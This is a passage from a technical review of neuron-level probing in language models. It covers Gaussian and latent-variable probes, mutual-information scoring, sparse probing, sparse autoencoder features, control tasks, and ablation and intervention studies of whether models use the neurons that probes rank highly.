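Each of BERT's Gaussians has 296,064 numbers to estimate, so the probe can easily memorise its training words. Training data are often scarce. The English training set has 9,359 past-tense words, but the Belarusian one has only 912 words in the genitive case. If a value has fewer training words than there are dimensions, its measured covariance matrix has no inverse, and the Gaussian density can't be computed.

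Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore start from a prior, a distribution over plausible means and covariances before any data come in. They chose the Gaussian–inverse-Wishart prior because it can be combined with the data exactly, and they use the single most probable mean and covariance after seeing the training words. With their settings, and leaving out a negligible term, the covariance estimate is

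Σᵥ = (Λ₀ + *S*ᵥ) / (*N*ᵥ + 2*d* + 4)

*N*ᵥ is the number of training words with value *v*, *d* is the number of dimensions, and *S*ᵥ is *N*ᵥ times the measured covariance. Λ₀ is a matrix with the measured variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding Λ₀ to *S*ᵥ is like adding one extra word whose dimensions are uncorrelated. This makes the matrix invertible and hardly changes the correlations.

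As printed, the formula also shrinks the variances. For BERT, 2*d* + 4 is 1,540, so the variances for the 912 Belarusian genitives are only 37% of their measured size. Gaussians that are too narrow give probabilities that are too extreme, so the probe would be overconfident about values with few examples.

### When an uninformative dimension helps

Suppose that past-tense verbs have the mean (−1, 0) in two dimensions, present-tense verbs have the mean (1, 0), and the tenses are equally common. Within each tense, both dimensions have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The second dimension has the same distribution for both tenses, so by itself it contains no information about tense.

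A common measure of how far apart two such groups lie is the squared separation, the squared distance between the means relative to the spread:

*D*² = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)

With the first dimension alone, the means are 2 apart and the variance is 1, so *D*² is 4. With both dimensions, the top left entry of Σ⁻¹ is 1/(1 − 0.8²) = 2.78, and *D*² becomes 4 × 2.78 = 11.1.

| Dimensions used | Squared separation | Best possible accuracy |
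|---|---|---|
| First only | 4 | 84% |
| Second only | 0 | 50% |
| Both | 11.1 | 95% |

The second dimension helps because it reveals part of the noise in the first. Suppose it tracks sentence length and that long sentences also push the first dimension up. Using only the first number, the probe gives a verb at (0.5, 1.5) a 0.73 probability of being present tense. But a second number of 1.5 means that the first is probably inflated by about 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Subtracting this gives −0.7, which is close to the past-tense mean. With both numbers, the probability of present tense falls to 0.02.

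A greedy search would pick the first dimension and then quite possibly the second, which tracks sentence length. A third dimension that did track tense, with means of −0.5 and 0.5 and no correlation with the first, would raise the squared separation only from 4 to 5, so the search would pick the second instead. A selected dimension therefore need not encode the property. Someone who labelled both selected dimensions "tense" would be wrong about the second, and the words that activate it most would show no pattern of tense. Ranking dimensions by weight has the same problem, since a linear probe fitted to this example would weight the two dimensions about 5.6 and −4.4. Finding out which selected dimensions track tense requires testing each one alone.

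Greedy search can also miss informative dimensions. Suppose that two dimensions each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both tenses, but their correlation is 0.8 for past-tense verbs and −0.8 for present-tense ones. Together they help predict tense, because values with the same sign are more likely for past-tense verbs and values with opposite signs for present-tense ones. Since neither dimension helps on its own, a search that adds one dimension at a time may never select either.

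### Scoring a set in bits

Accuracy can look impressive when a probe has found nothing. On Latin, the Gaussian probe was right slightly more than 65% of the time on average, but 65% is also what one gets by always guessing the most common value. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore rely mainly on mutual information, which is the uncertainty about a property before seeing the vector minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

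MI(*V*; *H*_C) = H(*V*) − H(*V* | *H*_C)

Both terms are entropies, which measure uncertainty in bits. The English test set has 940 present-tense and 981 past-tense words, so H(*V*) is almost exactly 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The second term depends on the true distribution of BERT's vectors, which nobody knows, so the researchers replace it with the probe's average loss on the correct answers, where the loss for each word is −log₂ *p*(*v* | *h*_C). Apart from sampling error, this average can't be less than the true remaining uncertainty, so subtracting it from H(*V*) gives a lower bound on the information about tense in the chosen dimensions. If a probe always gives the correct tense a probability of 0.9, its average loss is 0.15 bits, so the dimensions contain at least 0.85 bits of information about tense.

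The bound can be very loose. Suppose another probe assigns the correct tense a probability of 0.9 on nine words out of ten and 0.001 on the tenth. It is right 90% of the time, but its average surprise is 1.13 bits, so the estimate is −0.13 bits, even though true mutual information is never negative.

Adding a dimension cannot lower the true mutual information, but it can lower the estimate if the probe fits the new dimension badly. The researchers correct for this by giving each set the highest estimate that any of its subsets achieves. They then divide by H(*V*), so that an attribute with two values and one with ten are on the same scale. The result is the *lower-bound normalised mutual information*, which is 0 if the probe extracts no information about the attribute and 1 if it removes all uncertainty.

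### Results on 36 languages

The study covered grammatical attributes such as tense, case, gender and number, using annotated sentences in 36 languages. It compared the last layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, an older system that gives each word the same vector of 300 numbers in every sentence. The researchers fitted the Gaussians on training sentences, selected up to 50 dimensions on a second set and computed the scores on a third.

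With two dimensions, fastText scored 0.306 on average, about twice BERT's score. The difference shrank as the researchers added dimensions, falling to 0.053 at 50. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that fastText encodes an attribute in roughly 10 dimensions and BERT in around 35. As shares of the whole vector, these figures are closer, at 3% and 5%.

The Indic languages were the exception, with BERT already ahead at two dimensions. With 50 dimensions, fastText encoded most attributes better than BERT, but BERT did better on animacy, gender and number. Context may help at least with number, because "make" is singular in "I make" and plural in "they make", but fastText has the same vector for both.

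The figures of 10 and 35 are the points where further dimensions add little, judged from averaged curves. A curve can flatten because the remaining dimensions contain little new information, or because the Gaussian fits them too poorly for the estimate to improve. Both cases look the same because each set gets the best score of any of its subsets, so adding dimensions can't lower the score.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors are unlikely to be truly Gaussian, and that for some attributes their raw estimates fell as they added dimensions beyond a certain number. They also found two fastText dimensions that are informative about grammatical number in Portuguese but whose joint distribution doesn't look Gaussian. The Gaussian probe didn't favour this pair, and they found it only by fitting a different distribution. The method is therefore biased towards dimensions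 with bell-shaped distributions, so if it doesn't select a dimension, that is only weak evidence that the dimension doesn't encode the property.

### A probe trained on random subsets

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, also train one probe for all subsets of neurons, but they use a linear probe and drop the Gaussian assumption. At each training step, they draw a few random sets of neurons, set all neurons outside each set to zero, and adjust the weights so that the probe predicts better from what remains. After training, the probe works reasonably well whichever neurons are kept.

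In the formal version, the set *C* is a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity over which the model averages:

*p*(*v* | *h*) = Σ_C *p*(*v* | *C*, *h*) *p*(*C*)

This sum has 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, so the researchers maximise a lower bound on its logarithm, which for each training word is

E_q[log *p*(*v*, *C* | *h*)] + H(*q*)

The distribution *q* is trained along with the probe, and five sets are sampled from it at a time. The entropy H(*q*) keeps *q* from concentrating on a few sets. In the *Poisson* version, each neuron is independently included or left out at random. In the *conditional Poisson* version, the sampler first draws the size of the set, with all sizes equally likely, and then draws a set of that size. The second version should prepare the probe better for small sets. If each neuron had an independent 50% chance of inclusion, nearly every set would contain around 384 neurons,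 whereas about one set in 15 has 50 or fewer when all sizes are equally likely.

They compared these probes with the Gaussian probe and with the linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues, which they describe as the special case in which every training step uses all the neurons. The test covered 29 combinations of language and attribute in six languages, with 100 random sets of multilingual BERT's dimensions for each size. These are the mean scores in normalised mutual information, without the correction that takes the best subset:

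| Probe | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Poisson | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Linear, masked | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 | −1,067.08 |

The masked linear probe is best with all 768 dimensions, the one case it was trained for, and scores below zero on sets of 100 or fewer. The Gaussian probe's averages are very poor for large sets, but their standard deviations are more than twice the size of the averages, so a few very bad cases probably explain much of the poor result. The Gaussian probe tended to be more accurate than the new probes despite its much lower mutual information. Stańczak and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration, because the probe is usually right but gives the correct answer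 almost no probability when it is wrong.

For six of the combinations, they also trained a separate probe for each set of dimensions, which shows how much a shared probe misses. With 50 random dimensions, the separate probes averaged 0.36 and the conditional Poisson probe 0.21. With all 768, the separate probes averaged 0.81. So 50 random dimensions contain a good part of the whole vector's information about an attribute. A small set may be enough to predict the attribute, but the information is spread over much of the vector.

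When a greedy search chose the dimensions, the Gaussian probe did slightly better than the conditional Poisson probe on very small sets, but the new probes did far better on larger ones. The Gaussian's poor fit therefore probably explains part of the levelling-off in the 2020 results. If so, the estimate of 35 dimensions for BERT is too low.

The new probe also showed that different languages share dimensions. The 30 most informative dimensions for number overlapped significantly among English, Russian, Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Two random sets of 30 out of 768 would share only about one dimension on average.

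### Sparse probing of larger models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, extended the search for small sets of dimensions to larger language models. Their *sparse probe* is a linear classifier with at most *k* nonzero weights, so with *k* = 1 it finds the best neuron for classifying a property. They looked for more than 100 properties, from verb tense to programming languages, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

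Gurnee and colleagues probed neurons in the narrower sense, the units inside each layer's feed-forward part. Each of these neurons passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes it more likely to be meaningful on its own. The vector passed from one layer to the next has no such step, so one could rotate it and adjust the weights that read and write it without changing what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect properties to line up with single dimensions of that vector. The BERT outputs in the Gaussian study are closer to this kind of vector than to the feed-forward neurons. Rotating them would preserve all their information but could change the number of dimensions needed to predict tense, so that number partly reflects the axes the model happened to end up with.

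Gurnee and colleagues first keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between inputs with and without the property. For small *k*, they then use an algorithm that provably finds the best set among the neurons it is given. For larger *k*, they train a probe, drop the neurons with the smallest weights and retrain, going from 256 neurons down to one. The first step would remove the sentence-length dimension in the example above, because its mean is the same in both tenses. The remaining neurons are more likely to track the property themselves, but the method can miss neurons that help only by correcting for noise.

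Some properties of whole texts seemed to have a dedicated neuron. One neuron was active on French text and another on code in the programming language Go. Setting the French neuron to zero raised prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest, and barely changed the error on other languages.

In early layers, by contrast, neurons that distinguished the phrase "social security" from its two words in other combinations were also active on many unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons' activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from the other combinations. This fits the idea that networks encode properties as combinations of neurons.

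Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but the trend varied. Programming languages and facts about people needed fewer neurons as models grew, while parts of speech hardly changed. For some simple features of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. A possible reason is that a large model has enough neurons to split a property among several. Where a small model has one neuron for words in capitals, a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

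The number of neurons alone doesn't show how a property is stored. If one neuron predicts "athlete" poorly and several together predict it well, the property may be mixed into neurons that also serve other purposes. But there could instead be a neuron for each sport, or the property could be a conjunction, such as "living female footballer". Gurnee and colleagues could rule out separate neurons for each sport by checking whether the neurons are ever active together, but they had no such test for conjunctions.

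A probe can also score well because the comparison examples were badly chosen. If they are random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will look like a neuron for politicians. One neuron in the study identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect). But titles made up less than half of the inputs that activated the neuron, and the rest were section headings. The random comparison words included too few headings to lower the score. Even the best neuron for passive verbs was also active on neighbouring prepositions and some participles, so "passive verb" only roughly describes what it responds to.

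Researchers still select neurons in these ways. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used an L1 penalty to find neurons that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. These neurons were spread over many layers, with a high concentration in the last.

### Neurons or sparse autoencoder features

If sparse autoencoders separate the properties that neurons mix, their features should allow smaller sets and clearer labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features at least improve probes. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and trained probes on 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features from Google's Gemma-2-9B. They compared these with probes that used the model's whole vector.

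The study picked the best method for each task on validation data, then tested whether including feature probes among the options improved the final result. With plenty of data, a feature probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. Including feature probes also didn't help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. In a direct comparison, feature probes beat the other methods only 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when the feature probes used every word of the text and the other methods used only the last word, but fell to 8.7% when the other methods also used every word.

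Kantamneni and colleagues compared small sets of features with probes that use every dimension, so their results don't show whether 16 features beat 16 neurons. They do show that a small set's failures are easier to explain when its members have descriptions. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did little better than chance on a French translation of the text. The researchers looked at what activated the feature and found that it responded to the English phrase but not at all to the French one.

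Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and looked for the single feature that best matched each property. Ordinary supervised probes matched the properties much better, and the researchers recommend supervised methods to anyone who knows in advance what to look for. Most features responded to only one of the four properties, unlike the model's original dimensions, so features may be easier to label than neurons. However, each property was usually spread over many features, and sparse probes generally needed about 10 of them before their performance levelled off.

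The same gap appears outside language models. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) trained a linear probe on all 256 dimensions in a model that analyses neutrino detector data, to predict whether the model's estimate of a particle's direction would be far off. The probe scored 0.925, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but no single feature passed the study's tests for that property.

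Sparse probing has become a standard test for new methods of finding features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for instance, evaluates its method on the 113 tasks using only the one or five most informative features. Such tests usually compare one kind of learned feature with another and often leave out single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that, without neurons as a baseline, nobody knows how much the learned features add, and that researchers should first exhaust what neurons can offer.

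*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons with the features of transcoders, which replace a feed-forward part with a wider one that has few active units. It concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". These features are also more dependable, since the features that change when researchers retrain a transcoder from a different random start mostly don't match a neuron.

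## Whether the probe's neurons are informative, and whether the model uses them

Researchers who rank neurons with a probe have usually tested the ranking with the same probe. Dalvi and colleagues measured how well their linear probe performed with the neurons it had ranked highest, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues scored sets of dimensions with the Gaussian probe that had selected them. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that this mixes the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They add that even a good ranking only shows where information is, and the model may not use that information.

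### Giving each ranking to both probes

To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov tested every ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe. They took one ranking from the linear probe's weights, one from the Gaussian probe's greedy search, and one from their own method, Probeless. They also reversed each ranking, starting with the supposedly least informative neuron, and added a random order. They tested the resulting 14 combinations of seven rankings and two probes on up to 150 neurons.

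Antverg and Belinkov tested two models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. Their data covered nine languages, including Arabic, Finnish, Hindi and Turkish, and 13 attributes, such as tense, gender and case. They took vectors from layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 configurations of language, attribute and layer for each model.

In almost half of the configurations, every best-first ranking beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. The others fell into two odd patterns. In one, beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with neurons in random or even reversed order than the linear probe was with its own best ones. In the other, the Gaussian probe's accuracy soon stalled or fell, sometimes below the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. The linear probe was then more accurate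 with neurons in random or reversed order than the Gaussian probe was with its own top ones.

Testing each probe only with its own ranking would suggest that the Gaussian ranking is far better in the first pattern and far worse in the second. Neither conclusion follows, because in each pattern the probe that performed better would also have done so with neurons picked at random.

Comparing rankings within one probe avoids this problem. Each probe was generally most accurate with the top-ranked neurons, less accurate with random neurons, and least accurate with the bottom-ranked ones, so all three methods do find informative neurons. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but better with its own for larger sets. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to the Gaussian probe's bias towards bell-shaped activations and to its greedy search,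 which tries every single neuron but a shrinking share of the possible sets as they get larger. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than the other two on this test.

### Control tasks

A probe can do well with poorly chosen neurons if it recognises words and recalls their usual labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced **control tasks** to measure this, and Durrani and colleagues later used them on BERT. A control task gives each distinct word a fixed random tag, so a probe can at best learn the tags of the words in its training data and guess the rest. A probe's **selectivity** is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and it is lower for probes that memorise more easily.

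Hewitt and Liang tried this on the first layer of ELMo, comparing a linear probe with small neural networks that have one hidden layer:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one, so its slight lead on the real task is poor evidence that the layer encodes part of speech nonlinearly. Considering selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. The part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read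 from the first layer.

That explanation also reveals a weakness in selectivity. The vectors encode which word they stand for, and the control task's random tags depend only on the word. Yet the measure assumes that a representation can't encode these tags, and so attributes any success to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the study's other tests pointed to the opposite. Selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents it as the baseline for a probe's accuracy.

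In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian one in every configuration once the probes had enough neurons, whichever ranking was used. Most part-of-speech configurations fit the pattern in which the Gaussian probe won despite using bad neurons. Much of that task consists of pronouns, determiners and other function words, which form short lists that a probe can memorise. Antverg and Belinkov had made memorising harder by dropping values with fewer than 100 distinct words, which mainly removed function words, but many remained in the part-of-speech data. The greedy search may also favour memorisation, since it selects neurons that raise the probe's score, even if they only help it tell words apart.

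A probe can memorise positions as well as words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, one control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the original probes scored 0.28 higher on average than the shuffled control, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

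### Ranking by differences between averages

Probeless avoids memorisation by training nothing. For each value *z* of an attribute, it averages the vectors of all words with that value to get a mean vector *q*(*z*). A neuron's score is the sum of the absolute differences between its means:

*r* = Σ |*q*(*z*) − *q*(*z*′)|, over all pairs of values *z* and *z*′

Here are three neurons with invented means, counting each pair of tenses once:

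| Neuron | Past | Present | Future | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 + 1.9 + 0.1 = 3.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |

Neuron A ranks first because it separates the past from the other two tenses. The method misses neurons that help only in combination with others, as does the first step of Gurnee and colleagues' sparse probing. The score also doesn't account for how much a neuron's activations vary within each tense. If neuron C's activations were 20 times larger, its score would be 4.0 and it would rank first, even though its values for the three tenses would overlap just as much.

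Probeless gave the most consistent rankings across languages. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, its rankings for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons. Two random sets of 100 from the layer's 768 neurons would share about 13 on average. The Gaussian rankings were rarely as consistent. Antverg and Belinkov consider this inconsistency a possible weakness, but redundancy could also explain it. If several neurons carry nearly the same information, a greedy search needs only one of them and may pick different ones for Spanish and French.

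In XLM-R, the Probeless rankings overlapped at least as much as expected by chance for every pair of configurations, including pairs with different attributes. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that some of XLM-R's neurons encode several attributes. But Probeless ranks neurons by differences in mean activation and ignores spread, so a few neurons with very large activations could also produce this overlap. This is less likely to explain the overlap between languages, because Stańczak and colleagues also found it, especially for number and gender, using a probe that doesn't rank neurons by differences in means.

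Fan and colleagues compared the rankings by how well each agreed with a consensus of other methods. Probeless agreed better than the elastic-net ranking in most cases, scoring 0.368 against 0.342 when the consensus combined four methods. But methods can share a bias, and agreement between them doesn't show that a model uses the neurons they rank highly.

### Moving the neurons

To test whether the model uses the neurons, Antverg and Belinkov changed them and looked at the words the model produced. They gave it unmasked sentences, changed the top-ranked neurons at layer 2, 7 or 12 for every word with the attribute, and ran the remaining layers. So the model only had to reproduce words it had already seen, which is easier than predicting missing ones.

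Ablation, the first method tried, had little effect. In most configurations, the output stayed the same even with about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2 set to zero, or 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12. When errors appeared, the model mostly produced common words such as "and". With 600 to 700 neurons set to zero, it produced meaningless punctuation. In some configurations, removing the supposedly least important neurons first worked better than removing the most important first.

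They then tried what they call *translation*, in the geometric sense of moving a point. To turn a word with value *z* into one with value *z*′, they shift each selected neuron in the direction of the new value's mean:

*h* ← *h* + α(*q*(*z*′) − *q*(*z*))

The coefficient α is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls towards 0 for the lowest-ranked. If neuron A from the table ranked first, changing past tense to present would raise its activation by 8 × 1.8 = 14.4, taking it far above the present-tense mean.

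An intervention on tense should turn "makes" into "made". If the model outputs "prepared" instead, the intervention has also damaged the word's meaning. Antverg and Belinkov therefore counted how often the output kept the word's dictionary form but had a different value of the attribute, which they call *correct lemma, wrong value*. They raised the number of neurons until this rate levelled off. The software that analysed the output covered only English, Spanish and French, so there are 24 results per model, from eight combinations of language and attribute at three layers. Averaging these gives the following rates, with the average number of neurons in brackets:

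| Model | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 21% (93) | 16% (91) | 25% (59) |
| XLM-R | 20% (79) | 9% (90) | 20% (51) |
| Three single-language models | 36% (51) | 32% (53) | 36% (33) |

The Gaussian ranking came last on all three rows, although it had been the best at finding small informative sets of neurons. In multilingual BERT, Probeless had the highest rate in 19 of the 24 cases. The linear ranking did better on English tense, where it changed 51% of words correctly at the last layer with 60 neurons, compared with 46% for Probeless with 30. English number was hard to change with any ranking, and the best result in multilingual BERT was 17%.

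Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons the model uses. But part of its advantage may come from the test itself. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its means, and Probeless ranks neurons by the same difference. For an attribute with two values, no other ranking produces a larger total change from the same number of neurons. Antverg and Belinkov identified a similar problem in probing, where a ranking does well on the test that resembles it. A fairer comparison would shift every set of neurons by the same total amount.

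The larger shifts also did more damage. Shifting 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender at layer 2 made the model produce a different word 49% of the time, and 37% of all words changed only in gender. About a quarter of the changes were therefore not limited to gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero changed only 1% of the words, and none in the intended way. Even shifting neurons had little effect when they were chosen from a random ranking, and no effect when they were chosen from a reversed ranking.

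### Switching the tense of a translation

In an earlier study of machine translation, a probe picked neurons that turned out to control the output. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, worked with LSTM systems whose encoder had 500 neurons in its top layer. They matched each English word with its counterpart in the translation, then fitted a small Gaussian classifier for each neuron to predict the translated word's tense from the neuron's activation on the English word. The probe was thus trained to predict a property of the output, which is one plausible reason the neurons it found affected the translation.

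To change the tense of a verb, they set the best neuron to

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are its mean activations for the two tenses, and β controls how far the new value lies from them. They counted a success when the verb's counterpart in the new translation had the desired tense. With one neuron and the best value they tried, the English–Spanish system gave these results:

| Original tense | Switched | Unchanged | Both tenses | No tense | Success rate |
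|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 820 | 85 | 9 | 311 | 67% |
| Present | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 49% |

Fewer than one verb in ten kept its original tense. Many of the failures had lost their tense, which Bau and colleagues count as a partial success. The best setting lowered translation quality by about 2 BLEU points.

Number and gender were harder to control. Changing the five best neurons worked 37% of the time for number and 21% for gender, and changing more neurons didn't help. Bau and colleagues suggest that the system distributes these properties over more neurons than it does tense. In one of their examples, raising a number neuron's activation too far also changed the meaning. The Spanish for "the interested parties" went from plural to a correct singular, "la parte interesada", and then to "gran útil", which is singular but means nothing like the original.

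Bau and colleagues set some neurons far outside the range of −1 to 1 in which an LSTM's activations normally lie. A setting of 0 was enough to put "supported" into the present tense in Spanish, but they used −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, which doesn't usually mark tense on the verb. The French and Chinese examples show that the decoder responds to the neuron, but they give little evidence of how much it contributes at normal values.

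Comparing models trained for different purposes gives further evidence that the systems use tense. A tense neuron in an English–Arabic system had correlations of up to 0.69 with neurons in other Arabic and French systems. In networks trained only to copy English, the strongest correlation was 0.33. Singling out tense is less useful for copying a sentence than for choosing a verb form in another language.

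### Probe-selected units in newer models

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) tested a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the representations of Google's Gemma-2-9B. They broke the representations into sparse autoencoder features and ranked these twice, by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how much the model used them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only on the match to the probe flipped 6% and mainly disrupted the probe, while ablating random features flipped 1%.

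Choosing which units to change by what a probe can read from them can make a model less accurate. *COMPASS* (2026) steered models by changing some of their attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. When it chose the heads whose output best distinguished correct from incorrect answers, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 40.8% to 23.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-4B. Choosing heads by their effect on the model's output consistently improved accuracy.

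*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) computes both kinds of ranking for the same neurons. For the first, it measures how much the log-probability of the correct answer drops when a neuron is set to zero. For the second, it sorts a neuron's activations into eight bins and measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about the label. The second score doesn't use the model's output, so the two scores can rank neurons differently.

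A small set of neurons can control a grammatical choice. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identified six feed-forward neurons involved in the agreement between "an" and a following vowel. Removing them changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. Keeping only these six neurons and four others that are always active, out of 86,016 in the same layers, largely preserved the predictions. The study did not use a probe to select the neurons, so it does not show that a probe would find them.

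### When ablation misses what the model uses

A model may use a neuron even if ablating it has little effect. Suppose neurons E and F both carry tense, and later layers produce a past-tense form whenever either is negative. Setting either one to zero changes nothing because the other still carries the information. Testing neurons one at a time would therefore suggest that the model uses neither, although it depends on the pair. As Sajjad and colleagues point out, finding such groups by ablation requires trying every combination, so researchers must use approximations.

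This probably explains much of the contrast in Antverg and Belinkov's results. Zeroing 50 neurons leaves information about gender in hundreds of others, but a large shift in the same 50 can outweigh that information.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that when a representation is redundant, deleting the part a probe reads can mislead in two ways. Suppose the representation holds the same value twice, *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting that copy makes the probe fail, but a new probe can read *y* from the second. If the model also reads the first copy, its accuracy falls even though *y* is still there. If the model reads the second copy, its accuracy doesn't change even though it needs *y*.

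Jiang found both cases in small networks that tracked the state of a sequence. In a task where the network had to report how deeply brackets were nested, deleting the direction a probe had found reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, but a newly trained probe still read the depth perfectly. Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly until no linear probe beat chance, the same procedure that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while deleting equally many random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%, so information that had looked unused was essential. A neuron is a direction along one axis, so after ablating neurons one should also train a new probe to see whether the information is gone.

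Probes can also be trained to handle redundancy. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) randomly hid parts of the representation while training its probes, which pushes a probe to use several copies of the information instead of one. Interventions based on these probes showed that question-answering models used syntax, while interventions based on ordinary probes had not shown this.

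The replacement value matters too. Zero is a natural "off" setting for some neurons, but if a neuron's value is always near 5, setting it to zero may disturb the network for reasons unrelated to the property. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares setting neurons to zero, setting them to their average, giving them the values they take on another prompt, and copying values from a prompt chosen for the purpose. The last method resembles a shift towards another tense, except that it uses values the model actually produces.

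The effect of an ablation also depends on which neurons are removed. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that zeroing units in a layer's output, as Antverg and Belinkov did, could damage performance indiscriminately, and that targeting neurons inside the attention and feed-forward parts was more precise.

### What a ranking is still good for

A ranking of neurons can be useful even if the model doesn't use the top-ranked ones, because other systems can take them as inputs. Sajjad and colleagues describe a 2020 study that trained new classifiers on pretrained representations. After the study removed redundant layers and neurons, the classifiers for several tasks kept more than 97% of their performance with fewer than 10% of the neurons.

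Probes can also find information that a model's output doesn't readily reveal. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, probe scores for grammaticality correlated only weakly to moderately with the models' sentence probabilities (0.07 to 0.40 across six models and three datasets). The vectors therefore seem to encode something about grammaticality that is hard to see in sentence probabilities, which also depend on how common the words are. Judging neurons only by their effect on the output could miss this information.

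Interventions can show that a component affects a model's output without showing what information it carries. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions changed the predicted count, though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those positions, but replacing the vectors no longer affected the prediction. The intervention alone couldn't show whether the middle-layer vectors encoded the count or some intermediate signal that later layers used to compute it.

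## Describing a neuron by the inputs that activate it

A probe can only find properties that someone has listed in advance. Researchers can get an idea of what a neuron encodes without such a list, and without labels or training, by looking at the inputs that activate it. They run a corpus (a large collection of text) through the model, record the neuron's activation on every word, sort the words by activation and read the inputs at the top, which are called the neuron's exemplars.

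*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) splits any such reading into the *stimuli*, the inputs shown to the model, and the *arithmetic*, the rule that turns the activations into a statement about each neuron. With exemplars, the stimuli are the corpus the researcher chose, and the arithmetic keeps only the ten or twenty inputs that activate the neuron most. Both choices affect what the neuron appears to encode.

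### From coloured text to sorted lists

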